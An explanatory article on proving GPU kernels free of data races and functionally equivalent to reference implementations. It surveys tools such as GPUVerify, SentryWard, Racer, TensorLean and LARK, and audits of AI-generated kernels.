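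In faster GPU kernels, threads cooperate, usually through shared memory and barriers. A thread that reaches a barrier waits until all the threads in its block have arrived. Each thread can then read what the others wrote before the barrier. Threads in different blocks normally have no such barrier while the kernel runs.

Pasham (2026), in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, describes three errors that a compiler misses if it checks a GPU kernel as though a single thread ran it:

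- A thread's index is out of range. Without the test `i < m`, thread 1,000 would read past the end of b and write past the end of y.
- Two threads race on shared memory. One writes a cell while another reads it, with no barrier in between.
- Some threads never reach a barrier, for example because it is inside an `if` that only half of them enter. The threads that enter it may then wait at the barrier forever.

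### A write, a barrier and a read

Suppose two threads split the work on the first row of the 2-by-3 example, where the correct answer is 6. Thread 1 computes the last product and writes it to shared memory. Thread 0 computes the other two products and adds all three.

```c
__shared__ float part;
if (t == 1) part = W[2] * x[2];
__syncthreads();
if (t == 0) {
    float s = b[0] + W[0]*x[0] + W[1]*x[1] + part;
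    y[0] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
}
```

Thread 1 writes 9. Thread 0 has 1 − 4 = −3 and needs to read that 9 to get 6. To prove that it does, one shows that the write happens before the read, meaning that every possible execution puts them in that order. The argument has three steps:

1. Thread 1 executes its instructions in order, so its write happens before it arrives at the barrier.
2. The barrier opens only after both threads have arrived, so thread 1's arrival happens before the opening.
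3. Thread 0 continues only after the barrier opens, so the opening happens before its read.

Together these steps put the write before the read. No other instruction writes to `part`, so the read must return 9, however fast either thread runs.

Without the barrier, nothing links the first step to the third, so both of these schedules are possible. In both, `part` starts with a 0 left over from earlier work.

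| Write first | Read first |
|---|---|
| Thread 1 writes 9 | Thread 0 reads 0 |
| Thread 0 reads 9 | Thread 1 writes 9 |
| y[0] = max(0, −3 + 9) = 6 | y[0] = max(0, −3 + 0) = 0 |

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and neither access happens before the other. A test reveals the race only if the threads run in a bad order during the test.

If the two threads process all the rows in a loop, one barrier is not enough. Thread 1 can move on to the second row and write −3 into `part` before thread 0 has read the 9. Thread 0 then computes −3 − 3 = −6 and stores 0 for the first row. The code needs a second barrier at the end of each pass.

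Trying every schedule is impractical. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a block can have 1,024 threads.

### Checking two threads instead of thousands

GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, models only two threads, because a race always involves just two. Betts, Chong and colleagues proved in *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* (2014) that checking an arbitrary pair is enough. The solver treats the two thread numbers as unknowns that must differ, so one check covers all 32,640 pairs in a block of 256 threads. The remaining threads can still change the memory that the pair reads, so in its simplest mode GPUVerify assumes that shared memory could contain anything.

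Between two barriers, GPUVerify records which addresses each thread of the pair reads and writes. If neither thread writes to an address that the other accesses, the order in which they run between those barriers does not affect the result. GPUVerify can therefore check the pair as an ordinary sequential program, using loop invariants and an SMT solver as for `layer` in C.

Barriers needed a more careful definition than the manuals gave. Betts and colleagues wrote a small GPU kernel with two nested loops in which four threads each reach the same barrier four times. Thread 0 makes four passes of the outer loop with one inner pass each, and the others make one outer pass with four inner passes. This looked valid under the wording of NVIDIA's documentation, but the final contents of memory differed between chips from NVIDIA, AMD, ARM and Intel. GPUVerify rejects the kernel because it assumes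 that threads move through the code in step and requires that either all of them or none execute the barrier each time. When checking for races, it instead assumes that threads can run in any order between barriers. Each assumption is the worst case for the error being checked, so the result also holds for real hardware, which does something in between.

In a blind trial, an early version of GPUVerify automatically verified 49 of 70 GPU kernels. A later version verified all 162 kernels in the full collection, but people had to write some of the loop invariants.

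Faial reduces that labour by ignoring the data and recording only which array positions each thread reads and writes, and where the barriers are. In *Checking Data-Race Freedom of GPU Kernels, Compositionally*, Cogumbreiro, Lange and colleagues used it to find a race in a published tutorial on transposing matrices. As in the two-thread loop above, the tutorial's code lacks a barrier at the end of each pass, so one pass can overwrite data that the previous pass is still reading. GPUVerify missed the real race and reported two false ones, and an older tool, PUG, reported the code to be free of races.

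Faial also rearranges such loops so that every pass ends with a barrier, which lets it check each stretch of code between barriers separately. Cogumbreiro and colleagues proved in Rocq that this step neither hides races nor adds any. Of 227 race-free GPU kernels from real software, Faial verified 218 and GPUVerify verified 153.

Faial raises false alarms when an address depends on the contents of an array. For example, no two threads collide if each stores its own number in an array, reads it back and uses it as an index, but Faial cannot prove this. GPU kernels in a model server do something similar when they look up an address in a block table. A successor tool, FaialAA, raises fewer false alarms and found 10 undocumented races, according to *Sound and Partially-Complete Static Analysis of Data-Races in GPU Programs*. Its developers also tested it on six race fixes in the molecular-simulation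 package OpenMM and in Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training language models. For five of them, it confirmed both the race in the old code and its absence from the new code.

*ProofWright* describes a system in which language models write annotations for GPU kernels that other language models generated. The system verified memory and thread safety for 74% of the kernels generated for the first level of KernelBench, a standard set of programming tasks, adding about three minutes per kernel.

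### Copies that finish on their own

Threads and barriers alone no longer describe the fastest GPU kernels for language models. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have separate hardware units for copying data and for multiplying matrices (the tensor cores). A thread starts one of these operations and goes on to its next instruction while the operation is still running. Programmers therefore give warps different jobs. One warp keeps loading pieces of the matrices, called tiles, into shared memory, while another starts the multiplications. A thread can even race with itself if it starts a multiplication and reads the result before it is ready.

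*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for such GPU kernels. It works on PTX, NVIDIA's documented low-level instruction language, so it can check code from any source language or compiler, or from an AI agent.

These GPU kernels coordinate through a newer kind of barrier with two counters. One counts the arrivals still expected, and the other counts the data still on its way. When both reach zero, the current round is complete, waiting threads may continue, and the counters reset. In Wu and colleagues' example, each round copies two tiles of 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers. The counters start at one arrival and no data. The loading warp arrives and registers both copies at once, which changes the counters to 0 and 16,384. Each finished copy subtracts 8,192 from the second counter. The counters reach (0, 0) only when both copies are complete, and the multiplication can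 then start.

This can fail if the warp announces and starts the first copy before announcing the second. If the second announcement comes before the first copy finishes, the data counter rises to 16,384 as before. But if the first copy finishes before that announcement, the counters go from (0, 8,192) to (0, 0) and the round ends. The multiplication then starts while the second tile still holds old data. The older kind of barrier cannot fail this way because its counter only goes down.

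SentryWard has to show that no schedule can end a round early. It first simulates the GPU kernel once from start to finish, and notes the round to which each counter update and each wait belongs. Then it checks that every other schedule would give the same assignment. This requires four conditions:

- The program initialises each barrier before using it.
- All updates of one round happen before any update of the next.
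- A wait comes late enough, and early enough, to refer to the intended round. The hardware identifies a round only as odd or even, so a wait that comes too late could confuse round 1 with round 3.
- No incomplete set of updates that could come first leaves both counters at zero.

The faulty program fails the last condition because the first announcement and the first finished copy alone bring the counters to (0, 0). Those updates are the start of a bad schedule, so they show the programmer what is wrong. In the correct version, any set that includes the announcement leaves a count of 16,384 minus the finished copies, which is zero only at the end. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, but SentryWard finds the one with the lowest counters by solving a few minimum-cut problems, a standard type of graph problem with fast algorithms.

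Wu and colleagues proved that a GPU kernel meets these conditions exactly when all its schedules agree on the rounds. Within their model of the GPU, the check therefore misses no such errors and raises no false alarms about them. Because the simulated run finished, the proof also rules out deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever.

### From one order to one answer

Once the rounds are the same in every schedule, a single graph can represent all schedules. Its points are events, such as the start of a copy, the copy's effect on memory or the end of a wait. An arrow from one event to another means that the first happens before the second. SentryWard looks for races, which are pairs of events that access overlapping memory, where at least one event writes and no path connects the two in either direction.

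Most addresses are known once the sizes are fixed. Others, such as entries in a block table, are read from memory by the GPU kernel. For these, the user can supply facts about the table, such as that all its entries are different, and an SMT solver checks whether two accesses could overlap. SentryWard then relies on the cache manager to keep the entries different, and a bug that gives one block to two requests would violate that assumption.

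SentryWard makes a related check for memory that a GPU kernel allocates and releases while it runs. Every access must happen after the allocation and before the release.

If all these checks succeed, each read can get its value from only one write, so the output depends only on the input, however the threads are scheduled. SentryWard then uses symbolic execution to replace every read with the formula stored at that location, which leaves one formula for each output number. It compares these formulas with a reference implementation, usually a few lines in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks.

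For a matrix product, the reference adds the terms A[t,k]·B[k,j] for every k from 0 to K − 1. The GPU kernel adds them in tiles, with k = 64i + k′, where i is the tile number and k′ runs from 0 to 63. SentryWard checks that the terms have the same form and that each k occurs exactly once. It treats the numbers as exact, so the proof does not cover rounding differences. For attention, checking a rearranged sum is not enough, because fast implementations keep a running maximum and rescale earlier results when it changes. SentryWard has built-in loop invariants for this pattern and a few others, but it cannot prove loops that follow other patterns. Volta, Racer and TensorLean also compare GPU kernels with a reference or specification.

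### What SentryWard found

Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers, where a configuration is one GPU kernel with fixed input sizes and launch settings. SentryWard verified 105 of them, taking a median of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Another 17 had control flow that SentryWard does not support, and one exhausted its budget. The last two passed the race checks but did not match their references, and Wu and colleagues confirmed by hand that both compute wrong results for some permitted inputs.

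The 64 flagged configurations represent fewer than 64 separate bugs. For example, ten of them are variants of one FlashAttention routine with the same problem. Of the 64 findings, 33 concern the lifetime of a resource, 18 are possible races, 8 are barrier rounds that depend on the schedule, and 5 are other undefined behaviour.

Many of the errors are real. Developers confirmed and fixed errors in NVIDIA's matrix library CUTLASS, in the attention libraries FlashMLA and FlashInfer, and in vLLM. The vLLM error resembles the two-thread loop because one thread could overwrite a scratch area before the others in its warp had read it. SentryWard also found a race in PyTorch 2.8 that PyTorch's developers had independently fixed in the next version.

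Testing can reveal little about such errors, as the FlashMLA case shows. In this GPU kernel, threads exchange values through a buffer and then reuse it without a barrier. The kernel still passed all 1,534 of its test cases on an NVIDIA B200. When Wu and colleagues added a delay before some of the reads, 637 cases gave wrong outputs. With the missing barrier added, all the cases passed despite the delay.

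A bug found in CUTLASS was less serious in practice. The program could release memory before a read from it had finished, but NVIDIA's current compiler inserts the necessary wait, so the fix did not change the compiled code. The original code was still wrong, because the compiler is not required to insert that wait.

The same checks can show that a barrier is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues took 95 GPU kernels that had passed, deleted synchronisation instructions one at a time, and kept each deletion if the checks still succeeded. They removed at least one instruction from 83 of the kernels, which eliminated 37.7% of the synchronisation points that the GPU had been executing across all 95. The median gain in speed was only 1.0%, and the maximum was 15%. Removing the instructions also carries a risk, because each deletion is proved safe only for the sizes that SentryWard checked.

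That restriction applies to all of SentryWard's results. SentryWard unrolls every loop, so a proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens does not cover one of 4,097, and a server that handles many lengths would need many proofs. Making the batch or output eight times larger changed the verification time by less than 10% for three common operations, but verification time grows at least in proportion to the length of sums and sequences. Branches and loop limits cannot depend on the data, which is why the 17 configurations were unsupported.

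SentryWard also assumes that a write becomes visible to all threads as soon as it takes effect. Real GPUs can delay this, and programs use instructions called fences to control the delay. SentryWard would not detect a missing fence. Its model of PTX is based on Wu and colleagues' reading of NVIDIA's documentation. The compiler that turns PTX into machine code also remains in the trusted computing base.

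### Ownership and Lean proofs for GPU kernels in Rust

SentryWard checks finished code. NVIDIA is also trying to prevent these errors in the source code by having programmers write GPU kernels in Rust. Its *Introducing CUDA Rust* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In cuda-oxide, the programmer writes what one thread does, as in `layer_gpu`. In cuTile Rust, the programmer writes what happens to one tile of data, and the compiler divides the work among threads.

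Rust's ownership rules do not fit GPU threads directly, because thousands of threads need to write to the same array. NVIDIA's *The Safety Model* explains that cuda-oxide handles the simplest case with two types. The first is a thread index, which a program can get only from functions that read the hardware's own thread numbers. A thread cannot copy its index or pass it to another thread. The second is an output array that gives write access only in exchange for such an index, and gives nothing if the index is out of range. If y has this type in `layer_gpu`, each thread can write only to its own entry.

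For two-dimensional arrays, the type also includes the row length. Otherwise one thread could use rows of 128 numbers and another rows of 256. Row 2 for the first thread and row 1 for the second would then both start at position 256, so the two threads would access the same memory.

These types do not cover threads that cooperate. In *The Safety Model*, shared memory, the tensor cores and the copying unit all require `unsafe` blocks, so the programmer is responsible for the safety of the most error-prone code. Two threads can also race without any `unsafe` block, because cuda-oxide accepts an ordinary writable Rust array as an argument and gives every thread the same one. The compiler can also introduce errors. One of Rust's standard optimisations may copy a barrier into both branches of an `if`, so that threads of the same block wait at different barriers. NVIDIA turns that optimisation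 off for GPU code.

cuTile Rust has a stronger guarantee. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) proves that no GPU kernel written in its safe part can have a data race. The proof uses the memory model of Tile IR, the language into which cuTile Rust compiles, and this model allows for delays in the visibility of writes. It combines two facts: ownership prevents conflicts between tile programs, and ordering rules prevent them within one. The theorem says nothing about the compiler that later divides a tile program into threads, so that compiler has to be correct as well. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* also notes that array bounds still need checks while the program runs, although the compiler removes those it can prove redundant and moves others to the launch. Hugging Face already uses cuTile Rust in an inference engine called Grout, whereas cuda-oxide was still in early alpha in September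 2026.

In November 2026, cuda-oxide's developers released a preview that extends its guarantees to cooperating threads. A programmer marks a GPU kernel for verification and names the properties it should have, and cuda-oxide uses Lean to prove them during compilation. The three properties, which match Pasham's three errors, are that every index is in range, that threads do not race on a given piece of shared memory, and that all threads of a block reach the same barriers. A kernel with these proofs needs no `unsafe` blocks for shared memory or barriers. It also needs no runtime bounds checks, which matters most in inner loops.

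Pasham warns that the preview lacks some instructions and probably has soundness gaps, which might let it accept an unsafe GPU kernel. Even without these gaps, the proofs would not show that a GPU kernel computes the right result. If `layer_gpu` subtracted each product from `s` instead of adding it, it would still have all three properties.

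## How is a GPU kernel proved to compute the same function as its reference?

Catching a GPU kernel that subtracts where it should add requires a definition of the right answer, usually a reference implementation. The aim is to prove functional equivalence, that is, that the kernel and the reference give the same output for every permitted input. Most of the proofs in this section establish equivalence in exact arithmetic and ignore rounding.

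### Why the same operator is written again and again

A few dozen operators, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, account for nearly all the computation in a large language model. A correct but slow version of each already exists, so the only reason to write another is speed. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes how programmers rewrite the same operators for each generation of GPUs, each number format and each programming language. They also write separate versions for reading a long prompt and for generating one token at a time. vLLM's version of one normalisation step handles vectors of any length, while SGLang's version of the same step is optimised for the lengths SGLang expects.

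FlashAttention, a fast algorithm for attention, has gone through several such rewrites without changing the mathematical result. According to MLC's *Flash Attention 4*, the second version divided the work better among threads, the third used the separate copying and multiplication units of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and the fourth reorganised the code for Blackwell GPUs.

AI systems now write many GPU kernels too. In their 2026 paper on the equivalence checker Volta, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues name two companies that generate GPU kernels with AI, Standard Kernel and mako. Both test their kernels, but neither offers formal guarantees.

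Programmers usually check a new GPU kernel by differential testing. They run the kernel and the reference on the same random inputs and compare the outputs within a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because a fast kernel adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. KernelBench, a set of programming tasks, commonly draws five random inputs of one fixed size and accepts an error of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value.

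### What differential testing misses

Vu and Tan collected 82 bugs in published GPU libraries and asked why tests had missed them. Some bugs appear only for inputs that random sampling almost never produces. For example, the operator hardshrink should replace every number from −0.5 to 0.5 inclusive with zero. A version in the library attorch leaves exactly 0.5 and −0.5 unchanged but handles every other input correctly.

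Other bugs depend on something the test doesn't vary. A GPU kernel in Triton-distributed adds partial sums into an uninitialized memory cell. The result is correct if the cell contains zero during the test. In production, the cell may contain a number left over from earlier work, which the kernel then includes in the sum.

A test can also miss an error because it checks only the output. One GPU kernel in the library flash-linear-attention always writes 4,096 results per block, even if the output has room for only 64. Those 64 are correct, so the test passes, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever is stored after the output in memory.

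The hardest errors to catch by testing are smaller than the test's tolerance. InstanceNorm is an operator that rescales numbers to a standard mean and variance. The version in the library FlagGems stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v later, the code should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, which equals v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002 instead of 1, which is within any ordinary tolerance. Different inputs don't help much, because even with v = 0.00001, where the result is three times the correct value, the difference is still only 0.00002. A much tighter tolerance would reject correct GPU kernels that only add numbers in a different order. Vu and Tan warn that such an error can build up over millions of training steps.

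Testing a kernel at a single size can also miss mistakes, such as the following one in softmax. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It subtracts the largest score from each score, takes exponentials and divides them by their sum. For the scores 1, 2 and 3, the sum is e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.5032. Suppose a GPU kernel reads scores in groups of four. A row of three leaves one empty place, which should hold −∞ because its exponential is 0. If the programmer fills it with 0 instead, the sum increases by e⁻³ = 0.0498, and every weight is about 3% too small. Rows of 4, 8 or 1,024 scores have no empty place, so a test at one of those sizes cannot reveal the mistake.

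*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) planted this mistake and eight others in a set of 24 GPU kernels. Tests with varied inputs and a high-precision reference caught all nine faulty kernels and passed the 15 correct ones.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit of 2,638 machine-written GPU kernels from a public collection. None had been deliberately broken, and all had passed the tests of the system that produced them. The audit applied stricter tests, using other sizes, extreme values and lower-precision formats, and ran each kernel five times to see whether the output changed. It found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance.

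Most of the 39.5% comes from one check, which puts infinities and NaN values ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0) into the input and tests whether they appear in the output where PyTorch would produce them. Without this check, the figure drops to 8.7%. Some programmers may not have intended their code to handle such inputs, but Shah and Shrestha count these cases because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, and because hiding a NaN turns a visible training error into silently corrupted data.

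They also examined 31 disputed cases by hand. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to depend on the choice of tolerance, and they dropped 7 as out of scope. One kernel they describe multiplied matrices four times as fast as the reference because it returned the same memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the result of the first. KernelBench's usual check accepted 1,487 GPU kernels that failed the audit's stricter tests, but passing those tests still does not prove that a kernel computes the same function as its reference.

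### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

Symbolic equivalence checking removes the sampling. It runs both programs on variables and compares the resulting formulas. Vu and Tan illustrate it with two tiny programs, which look like this in C:

```
float A(float x, float y) { float sum = x + y; return sum * sum; }
float B(float x, float y) { return x*x + 2*x*y + y*y; }
```

For x = 2 and y = 3, both return 25, but that is only one input. The proof for all inputs has four steps:

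1. Treat x and y as variables with no fixed value.
2. Run each program and record formulas. In A, `sum` becomes x + y and the output is (x + y)². In B, the output is x² + 2xy + y².
3. Subtract one output from the other, which gives (x + y)² − (x² + 2xy + y²).
4. Simplify. Multiplying out the square gives x² + xy + yx + y², and everything cancels to 0.

The two programs therefore agree for all real x and y. If the programmer had left out the 2 in B, the difference would be xy. A test with x = 0 would miss the error, but x = y = 1 gives a difference of 1, which is a counterexample.

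The result holds only in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, with x = 10²⁰ and y = −10²⁰, program A returns 0, but program B returns NaN because the squares overflow to infinity.

Vu and Tan's tool, Racer, performs these steps on GPU kernels in PTX. It produces one formula for each number in the output. One of their examples is a bug in vLLM's rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its vector. For a vector of four numbers, the reference pairs x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The GPU kernel that vLLM used paired x₀ with x₂ and x₁ with x₃. With c and s for the cosine and sine of the angle, the formulas for the first output are:

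- Reference: c·x₀ − s·x₁
- GPU kernel: c·x₀ − s·x₂

The difference is s·(x₁ − x₂). It is 1 when s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the programs are not equivalent.

Racer applies the same method to the other errors that testing can miss. It gives each uninitialised memory cell its own variable, so in the Triton-distributed example the output is the correct sum plus an unknown u that doesn't cancel. Racer also tracks the address of every write, so it detects writes beyond the end of an array. In the InstanceNorm example, the difference is 2ε, and the size of ε doesn't matter because the comparison uses no tolerance.

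For longer formulas, the algebra software may fail to reduce a difference to zero even though it is zero. Racer then substitutes specific fractions and computes the difference exactly. A non-zero result proves that the programs differ, but a zero result is inconclusive because different formulas can agree at some points. If this test is inconclusive, Racer uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the outputs differ. This works well for hardshrink, where the correct and faulty versions disagree only at the limits. If all these attempts fail, Racer reports "unknown".

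A large output would require thousands of such comparisons. But the entries of a matrix product, for example, all have the same formula with different variables, so Racer proves one entry and checks that renaming the variables yields the others. For one GPU kernel, 16 proofs covered all 2,048 outputs, and the total time fell from 205 to 17 seconds.

### Why FlashAttention gives the same answer as attention

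Some fast algorithms do more than rearrange a sum. FlashAttention, for example, computes provisional results and corrects them later, so proving it correct requires an invariant.

Attention computes a score from a token's query vector and the key vector of each earlier token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The direct method stores all the scores, which causes a lot of memory traffic for long texts. FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks and discards each block after using it. But softmax subtracts the largest score from each score, and the largest may be in a block the GPU kernel hasn't processed yet.

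Online softmax solves this by using the largest score so far and rescaling when a larger one appears. Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 2, and the second has score 3.

- After the first block, the maximum is 2 and the running sum is e¹⁻² + e²⁻² = 0.3679 + 1 = 1.3679.
- The second block raises the maximum to 3. The GPU kernel multiplies the old sum by e²⁻³ = 0.3679, which gives 0.5032.
- It then adds the new term, e³⁻³ = 1. The sum is now 1.5032, the same as the direct calculation gave for 1, 2 and 3.

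The weighted sum of the values needs the same correction. If the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the first block gives 0.3679 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.679. Rescaling turns this into 8.711, and the second block adds 30, for a total of 38.711. Dividing by 1.5032 gives 25.75, the same result as the direct method.

For a proof that covers any number of scores, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores and v₁, v₂ and so on the values. After k scores, the loop invariant is:

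- m = max(s₁, …, s_k)
- ℓ = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − m), for i from 1 to k
- o = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − m)·vᵢ, for i from 1 to k

Before the first score, m is −∞ and both sums are 0. When a block with a new maximum arrives, let m′ be the larger of m and that maximum. The GPU kernel multiplies ℓ and o by exp(m − m′). Each old term then becomes

exp(m − m′) · exp(sᵢ − m) = exp(sᵢ − m′),

because exponents add and the two m's cancel. Every old term is now what it would have been if the GPU kernel had known m′ from the start. Adding the new block's terms restores the invariant. After the last block, m is the overall maximum, so o/ℓ is exactly the output of ordinary attention.

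The cancellation works for any m, not only the maximum, so a GPU kernel that never updated m would also be correct in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it could overflow. If m stayed at 2 and a later score was 100, the kernel would compute e⁹⁸, which is too large for the format. A proof of equivalence in exact arithmetic would hold for both versions, so it doesn't rule out this overflow.

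### Automatic checkers on production code

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 GPU kernels from 41 sources and found the 82 bugs, in 23 libraries. Of the bugs, 76 were previously unknown, and maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 so far. Racer detected 76 of the 82 automatically, 35 through its checks for races and memory errors and 41 by comparing formulas. Vu and Tan found the other six by examining cases that Racer had left as "unknown".

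They then considered how many of the 82 other methods would have found:

| Method | Bugs detected, of 82 |
|---|---|
| Ideal differential tester | 47 |
| NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer | 18 |
| Volta | 9 |

The ideal tester is hypothetical. Vu and Tan judged, bug by bug, what it could find if it had an independent reference, knew the launch settings that trigger the bug and could try every possible input. The other 35 bugs involve things like leftover memory, thread timing, stray writes or errors below the tolerance, so trying more inputs would not reliably expose them. Volta and compute-sanitizer, which watches memory accesses while a program runs, were actually run on the bugs. All the bugs in this comparison were found using Racer, so the comparison doesn't show how many bugs the other methods can find that Racer misses.

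Volta uses the same basic idea as Racer. It executes PTX symbolically in exact arithmetic, and for a defined class of GPU kernels it can always decide whether two are equivalent. But the class is narrow, and in 41 of the 82 cases Volta stopped at an unsupported instruction. It also compares only one block of threads from each program, so the comparison fails when, for example, one program computes four outputs in a single block and the other spreads them over four blocks.

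Racer found no problem in 1,698 of the GPU kernels (70.5%) and proved each equivalent to its reference in at least one configuration. The proofs hold only for the sizes and launch settings that Vu and Tan checked. Racer could not check another 499, for example because they had branches or addresses that depend on the data.

The check also misses any fault that a GPU kernel shares with its reference, because the two formulas still agree. Vu and Tan used independent implementations as references where they could. Otherwise they had an AI agent draft a simple reference, or compared two configurations of the same GPU kernel. For example, an attention GPU kernel in attorch has several "heads" that should each compute a different output, but all of them compute the output of head 0. Two configurations of that GPU kernel could share the mistake and pass.

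TensorLean, from Columbia University and the verification company CertiK, compares GPU kernels with a mathematical specification written in Lean. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the developers checked 149 instances of GPU kernels, including all the kernels in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4 and in DeepGEMM, a matrix-multiplication library. TensorLean proved 83 of the instances correct. Checking the other 66 revealed 38 bugs, 23 of them in FlashAttention.

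For each instance, TensorLean tries to prove that the GPU kernel has no data races, finishes, produces output that is correct within a tolerance, and leaves all other memory unchanged. Like SentryWard, the verifier from the previous section, it uses a happens-before graph to rule out races and then executes the program symbolically. Its race proofs cover all iterations of a loop at once, so it doesn't have to unroll every loop. For loops such as online softmax, it uses an invariant that requires a single query to an SMT solver.

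TensorLean first proves that the GPU kernel and the specification agree exactly in real arithmetic, then bounds the rounding error separately. This is stricter than differential testing with the same tolerance, which would accept the InstanceNorm error.

One of the bugs was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs. It resembled the FlashMLA race that Wu and colleagues exposed by adding a delay.

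TensorLean works on unmodified source code, but a developer has to write the specification. The developer can also add assertions to the source as hints, which TensorLean proves before using. Sutter reports 10,278 lines of specifications for 151,285 lines of GPU code. People still have to review the specifications, since a mistake in one could make TensorLean accept an incorrect GPU kernel.

### Proofs in a full model of the GPU

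A more general method is to model in a proof assistant what a GPU may do, and then prove theorems about individual kernels. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, built such a model in 2,629 lines of Lean.

In this model, each thread runs on its own, and each of its memory reads may at first return any value. Rules from PTX's memory model then exclude combinations of values that cannot occur together. In the earlier example with a write, a barrier and a read, the read could at first return any number, but the rules leave only the 9 that the other thread wrote. Koska and colleagues omit two of PTX's rules and interpret ambiguous documentation cautiously, so their model may also allow some outcomes that PTX forbids. A theorem that holds for every outcome the model allows also holds for every outcome that PTX permits.

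This makes it possible to prove facts about GPU kernels whose threads choose their work while running. In one example, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter and receive its old value. The thread that receives 0 writes 1 to x, and the thread that receives 1 writes 2 to y. Either thread may go first, but the addition is atomic, meaning no other thread can interrupt it, so one thread always receives 0 and the other 1. The program therefore always ends with x = 1, y = 2 and the counter at 2. Volta and Racer cannot check this program because the branch a thread takes depends on a value it reads.

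The proofs are much longer than the kernels. Koska and colleagues wrote 34,034 lines of proof for GPU kernels with a total of 454 instructions, or about 75 lines per instruction. The proof for a simple FlashAttention kernel with 67 instructions took 2,045 lines and uses the online-softmax invariant. A matrix multiplication for Hopper GPUs, with asynchronous copies and tensor cores, took 16,973 lines for 98 instructions. AI models helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. Koska and colleagues reviewed the formal model and the specifications themselves.

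All of this PTX code is hand-written. Compilers rearrange arithmetic and merge functions in ways that would make the proofs harder, and production GPU kernels are much longer. The proofs also don't show that a GPU kernel finishes, only that its result is correct if it does. Koska and colleagues separately construct one finished run for every permitted launch, which guards against a theorem that holds only because no run meets its conditions. The proofs also assume that the GPU kernel has no undefined behaviour. Unlike SentryWard's proofs, they allow for delays before writes become visible. They can also cover several GPU kernels in a row. One proof covers all three launches of a small mixture-of-experts layer, from routing each token to one of two sub-networks to producing the final output.

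*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) leaves nearly all of the proof work to AI agents and uses Lean to check every proof. A fixed translator first turns a GPU kernel written in PTX, CUDA or AMD's language HIP into a Lean program. LARK then generates proofs that no two threads race, and an agent steps in where a generated proof fails. Next, an agent divides the program into segments, such as one pass of a loop, and proves that this doesn't change the program's behaviour. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch reference computes.

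On a set of benchmark tasks, the AI model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operator GPU kernels correct, and Opus 5.5 did so for all five kernels that combine several operators. The FlashAttention proof used about 173 million input tokens. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which Zhang and colleagues had planted an error. A rejection alone is weak evidence of a bug, because LARK also rejects correct kernels when the agents can't find a proof, as happened with the two unproved operators. For the planted errors, though, LARK usually identified a cause, such as a race or a wrong result.

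Zhang and colleagues also took ten GPU kernels from open-source projects, including vLLM and SGLang, and proved nine. They first had to adapt the code, which slightly changed the meaning of nine of the ten kernels, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems are about the adapted versions. LARK rejected the remaining kernel, a softmax, because one thread reads a cell while another writes to it. This race is harmless because the first thread discards the value it reads, but LARK allows no races.

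LARK models memory as unbounded, so its theorem can hold even for a kernel that writes past the end of the real output array, which matters for security. The flash-linear-attention GPU kernel with 4,032 stray writes could in principle satisfy the theorem. Ruling out such writes would require a separate proof of memory safety.

By contrast, ProofWright, the system from the previous section that annotates AI-written GPU kernels, verifies memory and thread safety. It proved equivalence only for some element-wise operators, which compute each output from the inputs at the same position. Matrix multiplication and softmax are not element-wise, because each output depends on inputs at many positions.

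Other projects reduce what must be trusted. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a system that translates both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA code into Lean with a fixed program instead of an AI model. For 30 specifications, its developers proved that the translated PyTorch program has the meaning they intended. The system's equivalence proofs use 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of exact numbers. One can also write the code and the proof together. The programme of PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, lists verified implementations of all 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench. AI agents wrote nearly all of them in Kuiper, a framework for verified GPU programming.

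### What each method can handle and what it leaves open

An automatic checker is better for searching thousands of existing GPU kernels for errors. A proof assistant can be used to prove more about a single important kernel, if someone pays for the work.

| Method | Source of the proof | What it can handle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Automatic | GPU kernels with a fixed order of operations | Rounding; programs with several launches |
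| Racer | Automatic | Whole programs, including several launches and asynchronous copies | Rounding; sizes nobody checked; branches that depend on data |
| TensorLean | Solvers, with hints from developers | Unmodified production code, including rounding | Errors in the hand-written specification |
| LARK | AI agents, checked by Lean | GPU kernels in PTX, CUDA and HIP | Rounding; writes outside the arrays; asynchronous copies and atomic operations |
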